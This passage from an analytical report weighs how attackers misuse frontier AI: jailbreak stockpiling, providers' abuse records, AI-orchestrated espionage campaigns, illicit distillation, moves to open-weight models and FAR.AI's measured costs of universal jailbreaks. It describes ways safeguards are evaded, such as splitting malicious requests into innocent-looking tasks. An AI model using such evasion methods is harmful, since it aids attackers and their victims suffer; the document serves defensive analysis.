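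News of a jailbreak takes time to spread even when nobody is holding it back, so a delay between its discovery and its widespread use isn't evidence of stockpiling either. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which assembled 3,900 dated jailbreaks from 2023, describes how people discover a method, share it on social platforms and only later adopt it at scale.

### The comparison with software flaws

Governments and their suppliers stockpile zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws with no public fix. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, each a piece of code that takes advantage of such a flaw. Their data came from an anonymous research group that had supplied exploits to nation states (Dark Reading, *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*).

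For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the median time before someone else discovered and disclosed the flaw was 5.07 years. A quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted at least 9.53. Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years using an exponential curve, the same shape the essay assumes for jailbreaks. Early losses were somewhat faster than that curve predicts, since under it the first quarter of exploits would take about two years to be lost.

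Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last long enough and others rarely rediscover them, the US officials who decide whether to disclose a flaw would seldom vote to do so. The timing model favors holding back even more strongly. With a half-life of 5.07 years, an attacker in that model should hold a jailbreak for about seven years and would expect nearly eight times its immediate value. That plan would require capability to keep doubling every 4.3 months until the early 2030s.

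Jailbreaks probably do not last nearly as long as software flaws. Many software flaws survive because nobody examines the code closely and the program changes slowly. A jailbreak saved for a later model has to work after the provider has retrained the model and may have added new classifiers. The provider of a hosted model can also fix the model for every user at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install an update.

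The provider can also see most of what its users do. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because the code changed. None believed that a customer's use had exposed an exploit, although they knew little about what customers did. A jailbreak, by contrast, passes through the provider's computers every time someone uses it. Even a test of whether it still works gives the provider a chance to notice it, so an attacker cannot safely maintain a stockpile by testing it on each new release.

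Stockpiled exploits also need upkeep. Ablon and Bogart list the work of adapting an exploit to new versions of the software as one of its costs. The essay's formula leaves out upkeep costs.

Governments also keep exploits for a different reason. They want one ready when a particular target matters, whereas the essay's attacker waits for the model to improve. Many exploits are not kept for long anyway. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits went to customers, and another said about half did. In the talk *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, Ablon (2017) warned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. The results show that skilled groups can keep technical secrets for years, but they are not an estimate of h for jailbreaks.

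### What providers can do about hidden methods

A provider that sees only crude attacks cannot conclude that its safeguards would stop better ones. If skilled attackers are waiting, their methods should start to appear when a model becomes useful enough to them, possibly soon after a major release and from people with no record of abuse. A year with few serious attacks on a weaker model is therefore limited evidence about what the next model will face. However, there may be very few attackers who are holding back.

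Fixing jailbreaks quickly reduces the gain from waiting if the fixes also block methods that attackers have saved but not yet used. Cutting the half-life of these saved methods from 12 months to six reduces the expected gain from 90% to about 22%, and cutting it below three months eliminates the gain. To achieve this, a provider has to look for related jailbreaks each time it catches one.

A narrow repair can encourage attackers to save their methods for later. If the provider quickly blocks only the exact method it has seen, attackers learn that they will lose any method they use, while their unused methods stay unblocked. Bounties can offset this incentive by paying people to disclose jailbreaks now instead of saving them.

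Broad repair could lead some attackers to attack sooner. But they would then be using a less capable model, and the provider could study their methods before releasing a stronger one.

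## What do the providers' records of abuse show?

The decision rule and the timing model describe what attackers would do if they weighed their options carefully. The main public evidence of what they actually do comes from the providers, who ban accounts for misuse and publish some of the cases. These records are good evidence of who misuses frontier models and for what purposes, but much weaker evidence on whether a more capable model attracts more attempts.

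### A year of banned accounts

The most detailed record covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses what the people behind those accounts asked Claude to do. Automated safeguards and human investigators flagged the accounts, and the analysis included only those with enough detail about the activity. The 832 are therefore not a random sample, and they are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking that year.

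Guru and colleagues matched the activity on each account to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The catalogue groups several hundred techniques under 14 tactics, or broad aims, such as gaining entry to a network or stealing data. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

Most people wanted help preparing an attack. About two-thirds (560 accounts) had Claude work on malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

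Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the person appears, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so that someone who had built working malware would still score above zero, even without a known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack would succeed.

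They then compared the first half of the year with the second.

| Measure | Change between the two half-years |
|---|---|
| Accounts scoring medium risk or higher | from 33.5% to 56.1% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 in both |
| Searching for user accounts inside a network | up 8.9% |
| Automated removal of stolen data | up 6.2% |
| Phishing | down 8.6% |
| Developing malware and other attack tools | down 12% |

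The number of techniques a person used and their technical skill were both poor guides to risk. Because skill is part of the risk score, Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion piece, adds that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

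Using Claude for lateral movement was a better indicator of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

### What the rise from 33% to 56% proves

Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for hacking and that they are using it in riskier ways. A rise in the share of risky accounts cannot establish that more people are using AI for hacking. If 600 of the 832 accounts had come from the first half of the year and 232 from the second, the number of accounts at medium risk or higher would have fallen from about 201 to 130, even though their share rose from 33.5% to 56.1%.

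Better detection could also have raised the share, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, though they don't estimate by how much. In the first half there were about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one, and in the second there were nearly 1.3. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one. That is a big change for six months, but it's possible for a company that revises its detection after each major investigation. A smaller improvement could still explain part of the rise.

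Anthropic's safety classifiers also contribute to the scores, so a better classifier could change which accounts enter the sample and how high they score.

The score also counts how much the model helped. In an invented example, medium risk begins at 40 points, and someone who asks for a hacking tool scores 15 for their own profile, 10 for the likely impact and 12 for the model's help, a total of 37. Six months later, the same person makes the same request to a stronger model, which produces a better tool. The model's help now scores 20, and the total of 45 puts the account in the medium band. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this effect may explain some of the rise.

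That increase would be real for a defender, because the person now has a better tool, but it would not show whether the stronger model had attracted anyone. In the simple formula for expected harm, the average harm of a success would rise while the number of attempts stayed the same.

Changes in what people asked for are better evidence that behaviour changed, because they depend less on the score. People used Claude more for tasks that imply they were already inside a network, and less for phishing and for building tools in advance. Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using the model in live operations. But the shifts are small. Four late-stage tactics, including lateral movement and the removal of stolen data, together made up only 8.7% of all recorded actions, and the balance between early and late stages stayed stable over the year.

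The weak link between skill and risk also has more than one explanation. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* is a typical reading of the study, and the data are consistent with it, since a beginner's requests can be as dangerous as an expert's if a model does the difficult work. However, the way accounts entered the sample could weaken the link by itself. A beginner who asks for little is unlikely to be banned or to leave enough detail for analysis, so the beginners who remain are those who made unusually harmful requests. This makes skill look less important than it is among everyone who misuses the model. The sample may also contain too few of the most skilled people, because they may be the best at avoiding detection. Finally, the records show what people obtained from Claude, which is often not enough to tell whether an attack worked.

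### Two espionage campaigns

The highest score in the study, 100, went to a state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, whose campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. The group's members built scaffolding that connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available tools for testing network security, and then needed to intervene only at a few key moments. Claude ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole login details and decided what to do next. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure organisations in several countries.

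The group's scaffolding set it apart by allowing the model to carry the work from one stage of the attack to the next. A list of its techniques would not have distinguished it, because it used 30 and several low-risk accounts used more. MITRE has since catalogued the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, in an entry that lists individual steps such as searching a victim's database for the accounts with the most privileges. Guru and colleagues argue that MITRE's catalogue also needs categories for an AI system that directs an attack.

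The Russian-speaking espionage group in the September 2026 report, GTG-20006, kept people more closely involved. Anthropic links it to the long-established Russian state hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. A person chose each target, and the operators rewrote Claude's standing instructions whenever the automated work needed adjusting. Claude researched the targets, set up phishing websites, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access credentials, ran on a schedule with nobody present.

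The group targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source of evidence for this part of the campaign.

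GTG-1002 delegated more to the model, but more delegation does not necessarily mean more harm. According to Anthropic, a human directed every step of several of the most serious breaches in the September report. Automation reduces the labour each victim requires, so targets that were barely worth attacking become profitable.

Neither case shows that a better model led anyone to become an attacker. Russian state hackers were stealing diplomatic email long before they could use Claude, which helped them do it faster and in greater volume. This matches the NCSC's expectation that hostile groups will keep the same aims and pursue them more efficiently.

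### Whether skill still gives an attacker away

Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators have traditionally taken a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group, usually a state. Anthropic's best example is the French-speaking activist who, working alone, targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Another is a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated processes identified more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.

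These cases show that a small number of people can now do work that used to take a skilled team, but not how often this happens, because providers have no reason to include an activist who tried the same thing and failed in a report of notable cases.

Anthropic's own investigations also suggest a narrower version of the claim. Skill alone no longer separates a state agency from a determined individual, but investigators can still identify attackers from their aims and mistakes. Anthropic based its attribution of GTG-20006 partly on the group's working methods and choice of targets, which it judged consistent with Russian state espionage. In three Iranian propaganda operations, the users hid their location from Anthropic's access controls but then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for.

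If this makes attribution harder, it lowers the expected penalty, d, for anyone who avoids such mistakes. That would encourage attempts, although d was already small for attackers whom foreign courts can't reach.

### New attacks or cheaper old ones?

None of the hacking operations in the September report relied on a wholly new technique. Anthropic lists stolen login details, unpatched equipment and phishing among the usual means of breaking in. Some attackers discovered new flaws with Claude's help. The French-speaking activist, for example, broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. But looking for unknown flaws is an old practice, and AI made it possible for someone working alone.

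The clearest changes were in speed and scale. Some breaches took two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. In about 34 hours, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 corporate customers of a software company. AI agents did nearly all the work in that breach.

OpenAI has described a less dramatic change, reporting in October 2025 that threat actors were fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. CyberScoop described most of the hacking in that report as familiar work, such as developing malware, writing more convincing phishing emails and researching targets. A year later OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about propaganda. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company's view that two new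 campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

The two companies agree that the attacks are mostly familiar but disagree about how much of the work AI has taken over. They disagree partly because OpenAI made its statement about hacking a month before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign. The choice of cases probably matters too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly covers scams and covert influence operations. The company followed it with *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). An AI agent can take over less of the work in propaganda than in hacking, because propaganda's success depends on an audience that the operators do not control.

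Microsoft's July report covered the hotel Wi-Fi thefts, and Google published a tracker of illicit distillation earlier in 2026. Both support Anthropic's descriptions of the activity, because they concern methods that Anthropic also found on its own service, but neither shows whether the activity has become more common.

### Propaganda, fraud, weapons and biology

In influence operations, AI has made content easy to produce but has not made it persuasive or widely read. In its September report, Anthropic rates such operations on a six-category scale of how far the material spreads beyond where it started. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few real people responded, and Anthropic put the operation in category two. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic reached category four because a local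 radio station broadcast the material every day.

The campaigns OpenAI reported in October 2026 also relied on people for their reach. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The social media comments they generated attracted little attention. A Russian operation set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America, who apparently did genuine research without knowing who they were working for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named the two campaigns "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark". According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6, and they were the first influence campaigns it had reported as high-impact.

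That rating is evidence that propagandists who use AI can reach large audiences, though much of that reach came from editors and unwitting employees. It is harder to establish whether those audiences changed their minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

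Fraud benefits more clearly from scale, because a scammer needs to persuade only one person at a time. The China-based dating-app studio produced about 2.36 million messages with Claude in two weeks. Anthropic found no new method of misuse in the operation, only a much larger version of a service it had seen in 2025. For roughly every three AI personas, the studio also recruited one real person who could make the live video calls that convinced users the app was genuine. Other fraud networks use AI for several established schemes at once. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes an operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet that ran romance fraud, false investments and fake police investigations.

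In weapons development, Claude mainly helped people who already had the equipment and the expertise. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a software team to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one guided rocket and, when the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, highlights a comparable surveillance case, in which one consultant in Mali used Claude as the main engineer on a system for monitoring 25 million phones. Both cases fit the idea that a model provides only part of what a project like this needs, and that these users could exploit it because they already had the rest.

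The biological cases are the hardest to interpret. All five in the September report involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The application's stated purpose was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic reads the five cases as evidence that researchers in state programmes of concern want frontier models and evade controls to get them, not that a biological attack is imminent.

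### What the records leave out

Even a complete list of banned accounts would not show how many people misuse a model. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news, but the account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A rise in banned accounts could therefore mean that there are more attackers, or that the same attackers are losing accounts faster and opening new ones. The 832-account study has the same weakness because it treats each account as one actor.

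Totals of disrupted operations have a different problem, which is that they can only go up. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, an average of about two a month. A network may be one person or a large organisation, and the number a company reports depends partly on how many investigators it employs.

The providers' records mostly omit failed attempts, although a few individual cases include figures. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In another case, a company engaged in illicit distillation sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. Such figures show how persistent a single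 attacker was. To estimate the share of all attempts that succeed, a provider would need to publish comparable numbers for its whole service, including for people who gave up after one refusal.

Nobody can count undetected attempts directly, but some cases show how misuse escapes notice. Anthropic discovered the radio operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from an outside group, All Eyes on Wagner. The first article under one of the invented Iranian journalists' names appeared in July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's report, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout that time. Still more misuse goes unnoticed because people use stolen keys, services that retain no data or rival companies' models.

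The records also contain little information about timing, which matters most for testing the claim that capability attracts misuse. A test would need counts from before and after a model's release, made with the same detection methods. The 2026 reports from Anthropic and OpenAI consist mainly of case studies, and the 832-account study splits its year into halves rather than at a model's release. Anthropic came closest to a usable measure in biology, when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That review provides only a baseline, but repeating it with the same method after a major release would show whether interest had grown.

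## Do attackers seek out the strongest models or the easiest ones to use?

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 do not fit the pattern of more capable models attracting more misuse. The threat actors used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable, its strongest generally available model, or of the Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

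This fits poorly with the idea that attackers simply choose the most capable model. The decision rule allows for it, since a stronger model is a worse choice if it is much harder to misuse. But other explanations are possible, and they have different implications for safeguards.

### Why the strongest models are missing

Timing is part of the answer, because Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable came out in June. The French-speaking activist and the dating-app studio were active in the spring, so they could not have chosen it. Investigations also take time, so misuse that began in August might have come too late for the report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says was released on 10 September. Most attackers had no access to Mythos.

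Several of the companies copying Claude over the summer were still extracting answers from Opus in July, when they could have tried Fable, so timing does not explain their choice. The one exception in Anthropic's count appears to be Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3. Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

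This is direct evidence that safeguards can drive an attacker away from the strongest model, though it comes from the company that built those safeguards. Zhipu still chose a capable model, giving its hacking problems to the rival company's best model and using Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

Price may matter too. The strongest models usually cost more per request, which adds up for a fraudster who sends millions of messages. Someone with a stolen API key does not pay the bill, but keys often have usage limits, and they would reach the limit sooner with an expensive model.

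Cheaper models are good enough for much of the work. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another company to suggest short replies to its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. This split is some evidence that the studio considered more than capability when choosing models.

Some misuse of Fable may also have escaped detection. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, notes that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, though that would leave gaps throughout Anthropic's records, not just in those on Fable. The Next Web mentions a White House claim that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, distilled Fable, but Anthropic describes Moonshot traffic that went overwhelmingly to Opus. If the White House is right, Anthropic's count of one for Fable may be too low.

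Because the records mostly omit failed attempts, the lack of cases could mean that attackers rarely try to misuse Fable, or that they try often and fail. Counts of blocked requests for each model would show which is true.

### What people will do to get a stronger model

Illicit distillation provides the largest body of evidence that some people value capability highly. Anthropic says it has high confidence that Chinese companies ran the following campaigns. Each daily average is the campaign's total divided by its length in days, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns were active throughout May, June and July.

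| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals don't reliably show which company was most active, because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's daily average was more than half of Alibaba's. The attributions also rest on Anthropic's investigations of its commercial rivals. A US intelligence advisory contains similar accusations against six Chinese firms, and Beijing rejects those accusations.

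The companies went to considerable trouble. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. Moonshot secretly sent its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The service offered no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

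However, distillers are a special case because they want to take the capability itself. Fraudsters want money and need only enough capability to get it, so millions of distillation exchanges are weak evidence of how fraudsters choose a model.

Stealing keys to hosted models is closer to ordinary crime. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Attackers can run open-weight models privately without stealing anything, so the thefts suggest that some find hosted models worth the extra trouble. But a stolen key also provides free computing power, helps hide the thief's identity and can be sold, so thieves might want one even if the model it unlocks were no better than a free one.

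Demand for resold access is strong enough that criminals also cheat the buyers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. Claude's name evidently attracted buyers, though many may have been ordinary users in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

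The best evidence that a criminal wanted more capability comes from a Russian-speaking attacker that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. It had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms for money. After stealing an AI vendor's keys to several companies' models, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The attacker already had working keys to existing models, so free computing power can't explain the attempt.

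Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The episode shows that a restricted model can attract intruders within hours, although it doesn't show that these intruders wanted to harm anyone.

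### What many attackers settle for

In November 2026, the NCSC described attacks that look quite different. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* gives advice on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made scaffolding intended for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access.

Martin reports that the agency found the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. Noise matters less to someone trying many poorly defended targets than to a spy who needs to stay hidden in one network.

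Experienced attackers use these tools too. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC does not report how many attackers ran open-weight models and how many bought resold access, so it is impossible to tell how far the rise in attacks depended on weaker models. Attackers who run an open-weight model accept less capability, but those who buy resold access may be using a frontier model at a discount.

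Open-weight models are useful for some of this work. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, released in late January 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both released in the previous two months or so. Kimi performed competitively on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

An attacker can also use a strong model for one stage of a project and a weaker one for another. The consultant in Mali built a phone-surveillance system with Claude, but the finished system ran on local models on its operator's premises, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. Together, the cases suggest that attackers spend money or effort to get a more capable model when a job requires one and use whatever is convenient for the rest.

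### The case that safeguards only move attackers elsewhere

If attackers can switch models so easily, safeguards on any one model may achieve little. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. He thinks safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but attackers keep finding new ways around them. Attackers can also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals with little loss of ability. They may not need to remove the refusals themselves, because versions without them are already widely available.

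Attackers also benefit over time, because a developer can make its next open-weight model more resistant to tampering but can't change the models people have already downloaded. As techniques for removing refusals improve, even a model that once seemed safe may become usable for attacks. Rescorla expects well-funded attackers to be able to remove refusals without special expertise in AI. He concludes that society should focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

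Safeguards could even make matters worse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push people from services that someone can partly audit to places with almost no oversight. Gomes mainly criticizes restrictions on open-weight models, but the same reasoning applies to a hosted model that turns people away. A provider can investigate attackers who use its service and warn their victims, but it can't do either once the attackers switch to running a model on their own computers.

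Gomes supports the argument with evidence that people evade restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither example involves an attacker who left a guarded model for an open-weight one. The employees were using public services, and the providers may still be able to monitor that use. Zhipu's move away from Fable fits the argument better, although it was to other hosted models.

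The argument can be made more precise with a simple comparison. Suppose a provider that only monitors its model catches a share c of attackers before they do any harm. If it blocks all of them instead, a share m moves to an open-weight model, where each does u times as much harm as they would have done with the hosted one. Blocking increases total harm only if

m × u > 1 − c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the blocked attackers move and that each then does 70% as much harm, so the left-hand side is 0.56. If monitoring would have caught a third of the attackers, the right-hand side is 0.67, and blocking reduces harm by about a sixth. If monitoring would have caught half, the right-hand side is 0.5, and blocking increases harm by 12%. A provider with good monitoring therefore has more to lose by driving attackers away, but blocking can still reduce harm even when most blocked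 attackers move.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

The main reply to the objection is that open-weight models are less capable than closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that they trail closed models by six to seven months in hacking. The best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in scores similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

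AISI's latest estimate is that open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That estimate covers advances only up to February, and in April AISI saw two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Epoch AI's October figure is therefore the better guide to the current lag. Both estimates compare test scores, so they do not show how soon criminals adopt a new open-weight model.

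A lag of a few months can matter a great deal when capability is rising quickly. On AISI's Zero Energy range, one OpenAI model failed completely, while the next succeeded in every finished run. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Some providers try to make better use of that time by giving vetted defenders access first.

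The delay helps only if defenders use it to get protections in place. In another Epoch AI study from October, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Delay probably helps even less against biological threats, because new vaccines and laboratory controls usually take far longer to introduce than a software update.

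Rescorla accepts that attackers who switch to open-weight models must supply their own computing power and will get slightly weaker results. These drawbacks are minor for a state agency but could deter someone who expects only a small profit. Such a person could avoid buying hardware by going through a reseller, but would then risk getting a different model from the one they paid for and having their login details stolen, as happened to customers of the fraudulent Claude service.

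Rescorla's argument holds for work that open-weight models already do well, because experts can simply switch to them. But an expert team that can already find ordinary software flaws gains little from an open-weight model that finds the same ones. It needs a model that can do something the team cannot, and that model may be available only behind a provider's safeguards.

The lag offers no protection when attackers move between hosted models, as Zhipu did. If one company guards its best model well and a rival with an equally capable model does not, an attacker can switch immediately. The benefit of one company's safeguards therefore depends partly on those of its competitors, whose models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks.

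Illicit distillation could shorten the lag. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek all publish open-weight models. In its own research, Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Preventing distillation would therefore help preserve the time defenders have.

Rescorla doubts that providers can block all distillation, because it is a small part of their traffic. OpenAI reportedly handled more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be about 0.15% of OpenAI's volume. Blocking only some distillation may not be enough, since Anthropic found that it can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

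## How much effort does it take to get past safeguards now?

An attacker who cannot get past one model's safeguards may move to another, so it matters how much effort each model takes to break. In 2026 several organisations published measurements of this effort in dollars, hours or the share of attempts that succeed. Each counted something different as a success, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

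### What FAR.AI counts as a break

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026, after testing the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The tests covered five risk areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. FAR.AI prepared 72 harmful requests for each area. Half are for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half have an explicitly harmful purpose.

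*AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attack as a break only if it is a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the requests in a risk area. Three automated graders check whether each answer helps with the harmful task, stays on the subject and contains enough of the dangerous details. An answer counts only if it passes all three checks.

FAR.AI put together 1,500 attacks, mostly by adapting public methods. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on a few requests. It then tried all 72 requests with only the attacks that had worked at least half the time.

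| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. About 6% of random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini, the share rose from 2% to 46%. The expert mostly did better in the same risk areas where random attacks worked. Against Claude and GPT, the expert did no better than random attacks.

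### How FAR.AI prices a break

The costs in the table are the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, so FAR.AI also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding it. This attacker tries each method on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100 more. The cost is roughly

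price per attempt × methods tried before one works × attempts per method

FAR.AI raises the estimate of the effort needed when the successful methods are close variants of one another. An attacker searching at random is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten unrelated ideas.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
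| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay far more, between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists only $24 for hacking with Grok, but that seems to be an average cost per jailbreak found rather than an estimate like these.

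The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum. If a universal jailbreak exists for one of those combinations, FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much. The minimum is the same for every combination where no attack worked, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break. A larger test that also found nothing would raise the minimum, even if the models stayed the same.

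These prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they cover only the cost of using the model, not the attacker's time or the price of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI varied the main assumptions one at a time, which changed the dollar figures but not the ranking.

### Why biology stands out

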